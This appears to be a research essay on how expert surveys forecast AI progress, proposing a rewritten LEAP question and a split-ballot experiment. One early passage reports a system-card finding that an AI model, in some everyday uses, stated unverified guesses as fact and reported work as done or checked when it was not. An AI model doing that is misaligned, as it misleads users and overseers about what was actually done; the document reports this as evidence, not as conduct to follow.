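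If the 4× meant that everyone did everything four times as fast, Redwood's rough model gives

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold speed-up multiplies the pace by about 1.75, and a 5.3-fold one doubles it. With an exponent of 0.7, which Redwood also finds somewhat plausible, a fourfold speed-up would be enough to double the pace. With 0.3, doubling would take a speed-up of about 21, still well short of Anthropic's fortyfold. Redwood guesses that the true speed-up is only about 1.55, so it doesn't claim that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

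The post's writer adds that believing the 4× would sharply shorten their forecasts, almost entirely because it would mean current AI is more capable than they had realised. A small part of the change would come from concluding that AI at a given level of capability speeds up research more than they had thought. Evidence about pace can therefore change someone's opinion of current AI, but a reader who saw only the new forecast dates would not know that this was why they had changed.

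Anthropic treats a steady pace as reasonably good evidence that AI is not accelerating its research, but the pace can also stay steady when AI is accelerating it. For example, if research were getting harder, progress without AI might fall from 10 points a year to 5. If AI doubled that back to 10, the chart would still show a straight line.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the new model was again above the historical trend, by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and concludes that progress was "not further accelerating". But the result would look the same if the pace of progress had doubled in the spring and stayed there. Anthropic's case against a sustained doubling due to AI therefore relies on internal measures that it has not published.

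The other half of the threshold, replacing the research staff, still involves latent ability. For this, Anthropic used a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. These failures occurred with the tools of the time, so better scaffolding might have prevented some of them. In the earlier card for Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic argued that better elicitation would not generally fix similar faults, because several full-time employees had been working on them for months. That is more informative about latent ability than a staff survey, since it is based on what happened when people tried to improve the tools.

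## The design options compared, and the question rewritten

Anthropic could ask five employees what they meant because its survey had 16 respondents. A survey of several hundred people needs to collect this information from everyone in the original questionnaire.

Answers in all of these surveys depended on what respondents thought of current AI, but the surveys differ in whether anyone could have checked those opinions. Nobody had measured whether AI matched the slow scenario in 2025, whether a top lab could build a laundry-folding robot within a year, or whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher if it had better tools. Respondents had to judge for themselves, and well-informed people disagreed. The virology test had a definite answer, but researchers found it only after FRI's survey had closed, and many respondents had probably underestimated how close AI was. Anyone could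 look up the record score on LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming benchmark, but the experts still expected far too little progress.

When current capability is a matter of judgement, survey organisers can only ask respondents for their estimates. When it has been measured, the organisers can also tell respondents the result, which corrects mistakes about the present. Neither step would have improved the LiveCodeBench forecasts much, because the error there was mostly about the pace of progress.

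### Seven options

The table compares how each remedy would affect the three-scenario question. Person A thinks AI has already reached the slow scenario, B expects it to get there through rapid improvement, and C expects it to remain far below that level.

| Option | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about today and 2030 | Tells A from B | Whether their views of today are correct | One more answer |
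| Baseline section | Also shows which abilities people disagree about | How to combine those abilities into one judgement | Several more answers, which may influence the forecast |
| Stated baseline | Gives everyone the same starting point | What the figure implies about other abilities | Possible anchoring; the figure can go out of date; no record of what people believed |
| Jagged-capability caveat | Lets people who expect uneven progress answer | A and B still look alike; everyone weighs abilities differently | A sentence or two |
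| Separate items by domain | Stops strength in programming from hiding weakness in robotics | A and B still look alike in each domain | Several times as many answers |
| "Already true" and "will fall short of all of these" | Gives A and C answers of their own | How far AI is above or below a scenario | Results are harder to compare with earlier ones |
| Measurable outcomes only | Prevents most arguments in 2030 about what happened | What a score implies about AI in general | Leaves out abilities that nobody can measure well |

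The caveat is the cheapest option and worth keeping, but neither it nor splitting the question by domain would tell A from B.

LEAP already has many questions with measurable outcomes, so dropping the scenarios would only remove its broadest question about capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also still uses scenarios for other purposes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey wave from May and June 2026 in which forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress, so that FRI could partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress. That additional risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a slow scenario, A will take it to mean today's AI, and B will take it to mean AI much better than today's. One extra question about the present would show which baseline each forecaster had used.

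A stated baseline also works well with a question about the present if the question comes first. Organisers can ask respondents what score the best AI system gets on a test, show them the correct score, and then ask for a forecast. This records any mistake about the current score and keeps it out of the forecast.

### What a longer survey costs

FRI left out its section on current capabilities because of survey burden, and evidence supports that concern. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that an online survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They also randomized the order of the question blocks, so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform.

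The effect of survey length on whether people start probably matters little for LEAP. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey open to volunteers in Croatia, of whom 75% started when they expected it to take 10 minutes and 62% when they expected 30. LEAP's panellists have already agreed to answer a survey every month, so two more minutes are unlikely to stop them from opening one. They could still tire of the panel over time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves, about two-thirds of the 399 people in the two groups when the panel began. People leave panels for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the surveys are too long.

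The effect of a question's position carries over better to experts, because they get tired too. It is particularly relevant to a baseline section, which would probably use a grid of similar items. Galesic and Bosnjak measured the uniformity of answers in grids. An expert who ticks "slow" for every item to save time would look like one who had considered each ability, so a baseline section should come early in the survey.

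Other studies have found smaller effects. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, notes that earlier research found more measurement error near the end of questionnaires, but describes the effect of length on web surveys as less certain. In Austria in 2021, Hanson and colleagues randomly sent 4,000 households either the full European Social Survey, with 274 questions and an announced length of 50 minutes, or a version with 92 fewer questions and an announced length of 35 minutes. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one. On the 121 questions that both versions included, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, a difference well within what chance could produce. They also found no significant difference in how consistent or varied people's answers were.

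Since removing 92 questions barely improved the quality of the answers, adding seven to LEAP probably wouldn't do much harm. The comparison is imperfect because forecasting AI in 2030 takes more effort than saying how far one trusts politicians. The Austrian respondents also received €5 in advance and another €10 or €25 for finishing. This makes them more like paid experts than most survey samples are, but the money may have kept some people from quitting.

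The AI Impacts survey provides some evidence about paid experts. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 an average of 96% of the researchers who saw a standard question answered it, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. But that survey takes only about a quarter of an hour, because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. FRI could similarly ask each of its 339 experts to rate three domains out of six, which would give every domain about 170 ratings. FRI would then know less about each expert's view of current AI, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to compare that view with the same expert's forecast.

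The length of a question's text may be a bigger problem than asking for one more answer. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) added an instruction to the text above a question in a German online panel, telling people to click on a logo instead of answering. The share who clicked on the logo fell from 79% when the text was 58 words long to 41% when it was 347 words long. LEAP's scenario descriptions take up most of three and a half pages.

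Experts are probably more careful readers than the German public. The odds of following the instruction were about twice as high for the most educated people as for the least educated. However, they were also about 1.6 times as high for new panel members as for people who had belonged for four to six years, so years of answering surveys may make people less attentive. LEAP's respondents have misread long questions before. David Mathers misunderstood the three-scenario question, and titotal points out that FRI excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because of "substantial misinterpretation". A rewritten question should therefore be shorter and should put its request after the descriptions, where people will look when they are ready to answer.

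### Earlier questions and supplied numbers

A baseline section could also change the forecasts that follow it. *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991) presents a model of how a specific question influences answers to a general one. Suppose a survey asks people how happy they are with their marriage and then how happy they are with their life. If the questions seem unrelated, the marriage will be on people's minds and count for more when they judge their life as a whole, which is an assimilation effect. If the questions seem to belong together, people may take the second to be about the rest of their life, to avoid repeating themselves. This can produce a contrast effect, in which a happy marriage makes the rest look worse.

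In LEAP, an expert who has just rated household robots might give robots more weight in her judgement of AI as a whole, or might leave them out because she has already covered them. Paying her or choosing her for her expertise probably won't prevent this, since experts interpret questions with the same conversational habits as everyone else. But FRI could avoid most of the ambiguity by saying that the overall judgement includes the areas she has just rated.

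The model applies less directly to a question about today followed by one about 2030, because neither is part of the other. The wish to avoid repetition could still affect the answers. Someone who has just said that AI is at the slow level may feel that the researchers expect a different answer for 2030, and raise her forecast. If so, asking about the present would make the forecasts easier to interpret but less accurate.

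Supplied numbers are harder to assess, because a stated baseline is supposed to change people's forecasts. An expert who believes that AI can handle 20-minute software tasks, and then reads that the measured figure is 1.5 hours, should raise her forecast. The change is anchoring only if the figure influences her more than it should. The evidence from AI surveys doesn't separate anchoring from reasonable updating. The biosecurity experts who knew the result of the laboratory trial mostly forecast something close to it for a repeat, which might have been either. FRI's extinction question produced a 750,000-fold difference, but FRI had both added examples and changed the answer format.

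An experiment could isolate anchoring by giving experts the same information in different orders. For example, FRI could tell all its experts that the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 6 hours and an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, but show half of them the 6-hour figure first and the other half the 1.5-hour figure first. If the experts who saw the larger number first gave higher forecasts, anchoring would explain the difference, because both groups had the same information. Knowing the subject may protect experts somewhat from anchoring, but less when they forecast 2030 than when they answer questions about their daily work, where they quickly find out if they are wrong.

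### The rewritten question

The version below combines separate questions, a short baseline section and the two added answers. As FRI intended, AI can still count as having reached a scenario without having every ability in it.

> **What AI can do now and in 2030**
>
> This question is about what AI systems can do, not how widely people use them. Count only systems that customers can use on the date in question. "Today" means the day this survey opened. AI has reached a level in an area if some system can do what the table describes, or better. It must be as reliable as people who did this work professionally in 2025, unless the table allows for mistakes or help. The computing must cost no more than a professional would have charged in 2025 for the whole job.

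| Area | Assistant | Collaborator | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Completes half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Completes almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Does at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Customer service | Resolves most of the complaints a firm receives, including the hard ones in the total | Can replace nearly the whole team | Does at least as well as any human |
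| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Makes rapid, incremental advances in automated laboratories with human assistants | Does years of research in months or less |
| Fiction | Writes respectable short stories | Writes novels that need only normal editing | Writes novels of prize-winning quality |
| Music | Makes 3-minute songs that listeners rate as highly as a typical major-label release | Makes 5-minute songs that they rate as highly as the labels' best | Makes albums that they rate as highly as a Grammy Album of the Year |
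| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home as well as most people | Do this in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

> **Part 1. Today, by area.** For each area, choose the highest level AI has reached today: none, Assistant, Collaborator or Rival.
>
> **Part 2. AI as a whole.** AI as a whole has reached a level if it has reached that level or a higher one in at least four of the six areas.
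>
> (a) Tick "already true" beside each level that AI as a whole has reached today. If it has reached none, tick nothing.
>
> (b) How likely is each of these outcomes for AI as a whole on 31 December 2030? Your answers should add up to 100%.
>
> - AI will have reached none of the three levels.
> - AI will have reached Assistant but not Collaborator.
> - AI will have reached Collaborator but not Rival.
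> - AI will have reached Rival.
>
> **Part 3. The panel's verdict (optional).** In December 2030, we will ask the panel which levels AI has reached. How likely is each of the four outcomes to be the panel's most common answer? Your answers may differ from those in Part 2 if you think the panel will misjudge AI.

The level names no longer refer to speed. FRI's slow scenario becomes "Assistant", so respondents don't have to decide whether a large improvement that ends at that level was slow. They also choose the highest level that AI has reached instead of the nearest match, so they can answer "none". If AI writes publishable novels but still can't load a dishwasher, it has passed the Assistant level in one area and not reached it in another, and respondents can record both facts in Part 1.

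Driving is missing because of this change. For cars, FRI's slow scenario specifies only that they will not be able to drive themselves everywhere a person could. No car has ever been able to do that, so the scenario includes no driving capability for AI to reach.

The four-of-six rule is arbitrary and gives robots the same weight as programming, so someone who thinks programming matters far more may find the result misleading. But everyone uses the same list and the same rule, so differences in the answers come from beliefs about AI and not from different ideas of what counts. Readers who prefer other weights can apply them to the ratings in Part 1, but not to the forecasts in Part 2.

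Part 2(a) repeats information that FRI could calculate from Part 1, so it is useful as a check. If someone rates AI at the Assistant level in only two areas but ticks "already true" for Assistant, the survey software can point out the mismatch and let her change either answer. Anthropic did something similar by contacting employees, but only those whose answers implied that its model was highly capable. An automatic check would apply to all respondents, whether their answers implied high or low capability. The software could also query a respondent who says that AI has already reached Assistant but gives it a 20% chance of falling short of all three levels in 2030.

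Part 3 gives FRI a forecast that it can score. Another reason to keep it, mentioned by a commenter under titotal's post, is that people are sometimes more honest when a survey asks what others think. titotal also proposed asking what share of the panel would agree with the respondent if progress turned out to be rapid in the respondent's own judgment. That would be interesting but difficult to score, because FRI would have to ask the same person in 2030 whether progress had been rapid.

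The rewritten question requires 11 answers, counting the ticks as one, or 15 with the optional part. The original required three. Asking for a present level and four probabilities in each of the six areas would have required 30.

FRI could repeat Parts 1 and 2(a) every year. This would show how the panel's opinion of current AI changes, and whether changes in its forecasts coincide with changes in that opinion. The main drawback is that the answers would be harder to compare with those from 2025 and early 2026, when the survey used different wording and the nearest-match rule.

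### Persons A, B and C answer again

On the invented scale from 0 to 100, the Assistant, Collaborator and Rival levels are at 40, 60 and 90. A puts current AI at 40, while B and C put it at 15. A and B expect it to reach 45 in 2030, and C expects it to reach 20. None of them is completely certain, so they might answer as follows.

| Person | Already true | Short of all three | Assistant | Collaborator | Rival | Old answer |
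|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assistant | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | slow |
| B | nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | slow |
| C | nothing | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | slow |

A, B and C now all give different answers. A and B both think Assistant is the most likely level in 2030, but only A thinks AI has already reached it. B and C agree about today's level but disagree about 2030.

FRI could also calculate how likely each person thinks it is that AI will stay at its current level. For A this is the 90% A put on Assistant, because A believes AI is at that level now. For B and C it is the probability that AI will fall short of all three, 30% and 95% respectively. The average is about 72%. FRI would have needed this figure to support its statement about a plateau.

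The levels are still coarse. Someone who expects AI to go from 41 to 59 would look much like A, even though she expects more than three times as much progress. Someone who expects it to go from 59 to 61 would appear to expect a new level. The six ratings in Part 1 would show some of these differences, since an AI at 59 would probably have reached the Collaborator level in more areas than an AI at 41. More levels would also help, but each would add a column of text.

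### Errors in a difference

FRI might also want a single number for expected progress. It could score the levels from 0 (none) to 3 (Rival), use each person's probabilities to calculate their expected level for 2030, and subtract the level they gave for today. A's expected level is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, a gain of 0.1 over the level A gave for today. B's gain is 0.8 and C's is 0.05, so the measure shows that B expects far more progress than the others.

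Subtraction also combines the errors in the two answers. People misread descriptions, guess, or choose a level in a hurry. If the errors in the two answers are independent,

error variance of the gain = error variance for today + error variance for 2030

Suppose the error in each answer on the 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the gain then has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14 points. If the experts' true expectations of progress also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of the calculated gains will be 100 + 200 = 300, and only a third of it will reflect real disagreement about progress.

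In practice, some of the errors would cancel. Someone with a generous idea of a "respectable" short story will probably apply it to both dates, which raises both answers and leaves the difference unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the error variance falls from 200 to 100, and half of the variation in the gains is real. This cancellation is a good reason to use identical descriptions for today and 2030.

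Noise affects the panel's average much less than it affects individual answers. If the 339 experts' errors were independent, noise would add only about 0.8 points of uncertainty to the average gain (14/√339). But averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the panel shares, such as the experts' underestimate of how close AI was on the virology test.

Rating errors can also create a false pattern. If an expert rates current AI 10 points too high, their calculated gain will be 10 points too low. Across the panel, people who rate current AI highly will therefore seem to expect less progress, even if the two beliefs are unrelated. It is safer to skip the subtraction and compare the forecasts of people who ticked "already true" with those of people who didn't.

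FRI could estimate the size of the errors by asking some panellists the same questions again a few weeks later, before their opinions had much time to change. It has already repeated the technological Richter scale question, but nine months after first asking it. In that time, 26% of the participants moved their forecast by more than one level, but some of them had surely changed their minds, so the figure doesn't measure noise alone.

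### A split-ballot experiment

FRI can test whether the rewritten question's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For years, AI Impacts has randomly assigned different versions of its questions to paid experts, and it has found that some answers depend heavily on wording while others hardly do. In 2023, four versions of its question about human extinction or a similar disaster all had median answers of 5% or 10%.

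FRI could randomly vary two features of the rewritten question.

The first is whether experts consider current AI before or after forecasting. Half of them would answer Part 1 and Part 2(a) before forecasting, as above. The other half would forecast first, answer the rest of the month's survey, and rate current AI last. Everyone answers the same questions, so FRI gets complete data from both halves. If the forecasts differ, it is because thinking about the present first changed them. FRI can also check whether the half that rated current AI early gave hastier answers in the rest of the survey.

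The other feature is the bottom of the scale. Half of the experts would see the four outcomes listed above, and the other half would see a single option, "AI will not have reached Collaborator", in place of the lowest two. Both groups should give the same chance of reaching Collaborator, since dividing an outcome in two doesn't make it more likely. If the experts who see all four outcomes give Collaborator and Rival less probability, the list of options has influenced their forecasts, as Bouchard suspected it did in the original.

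Varying both features produces four groups of about 85 people, but each comparison still uses the whole panel, because half of the people in every comparison have one version of the feature and half have the other. With groups of 170 and 169, the smallest difference that FRI would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level is

smallest difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/170 + 1/169) = 2.80 × 0.1086 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

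The 1.96 is the significance threshold for a two-sided test. The 0.84 puts the expected result far enough above that threshold that the observed result will fall below it by chance only 20% of the time. The square root is the uncertainty in the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

A difference of 0.30 standard deviations is quite large in percentage points. The middle half of the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the slow scenario between 16.8% and 60%. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation was about 32 points. The chance of moderate or rapid progress is the remainder, so it varied by the same amount. The experiment would therefore reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more in the chance of reaching Collaborator. It would probably not detect the effect of a wording change that moved the average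 from 60% to 65%.

| Sample | Size | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All LEAP experts | 339 | 0.30 |
| Experts who answered the second wave | 277 | 0.34 |
| Experts and superforecasters together | 399 | 0.28 |
| LEAP's members of the public | about 1,400 | 0.15 |
| AI Impacts respondents in 2023 | 2,778 | 0.11 |

To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, FRI would need about 790 experts. It could get closer with its existing panel by adjusting for each expert's answers to the scenario question in earlier waves. If the old and new answers had a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment would reduce the unexplained variation by a fifth and lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.24 standard deviations, or 8 points. The public sample is large enough to find smaller effects, but members of the public may know less about current AI and respond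 differently to questions about it.

The experiment is too small to provide much evidence on whether one feature changes the effect of the other. Testing this requires comparing differences between the four small groups, which doubles the smallest detectable effect to about 0.61 standard deviations.

FRI should also assign people to versions at random throughout the survey period. News about AI that comes out while the survey is open will then affect all the groups about equally. METR's result for Claude Mythos, for example, came out three days before the time-horizon survey closed.

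Bouchard and Crisford made different criticisms, and the experiment could support one without the other. It would support Bouchard's concern about anchoring if adding the bottom option lowered respondents' estimates of the chance of reaching Collaborator by 10 points or more. Crisford objected that a single answer mixes views of current AI with views of progress. Whether that is right depends on how people who favour the same outcome for 2030 rate AI today, even if the groups' forecasts don't differ. If 95 experts considered Assistant the most likely level in 2030, and about half of them ticked it as already true, Crisford would be right that the original answer had combined people with very different expectations of progress. FRI could estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points.

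The results would support the original design if nearly everyone who chose the same level for 2030 also gave the same rating for today, because the baseline section would then add little. They would also support it if the early questions about current AI clearly harmed the rest of the survey. With groups this size, FRI would have a good chance of noticing if the share of people who quit rose from 5% to about 14%, or if later answers became considerably faster or more uniform. It could miss a smaller increase in burden, so it should also ask people how tiring they found the survey.

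A finding of no significant difference between the forecasts would need careful interpretation. Even if the two halves gave the same average chance of reaching Collaborator, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about -7 to +7 percentage points. That would rule out the large distortions Bouchard feared, but not moderate ones. FRI and its critics should agree in advance on how large a difference would matter to someone using the forecasts. Otherwise, once the results are in, either side could call a 6-point difference trivial or serious.

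The average forecast could also be the same in every version while the experts disagreed widely about what AI can already do. In that case, the original wording would not have biased the average, and FRI could keep using it to report the level the panel expects. FRI would still need the question about the present before describing that level as slow progress or a plateau.
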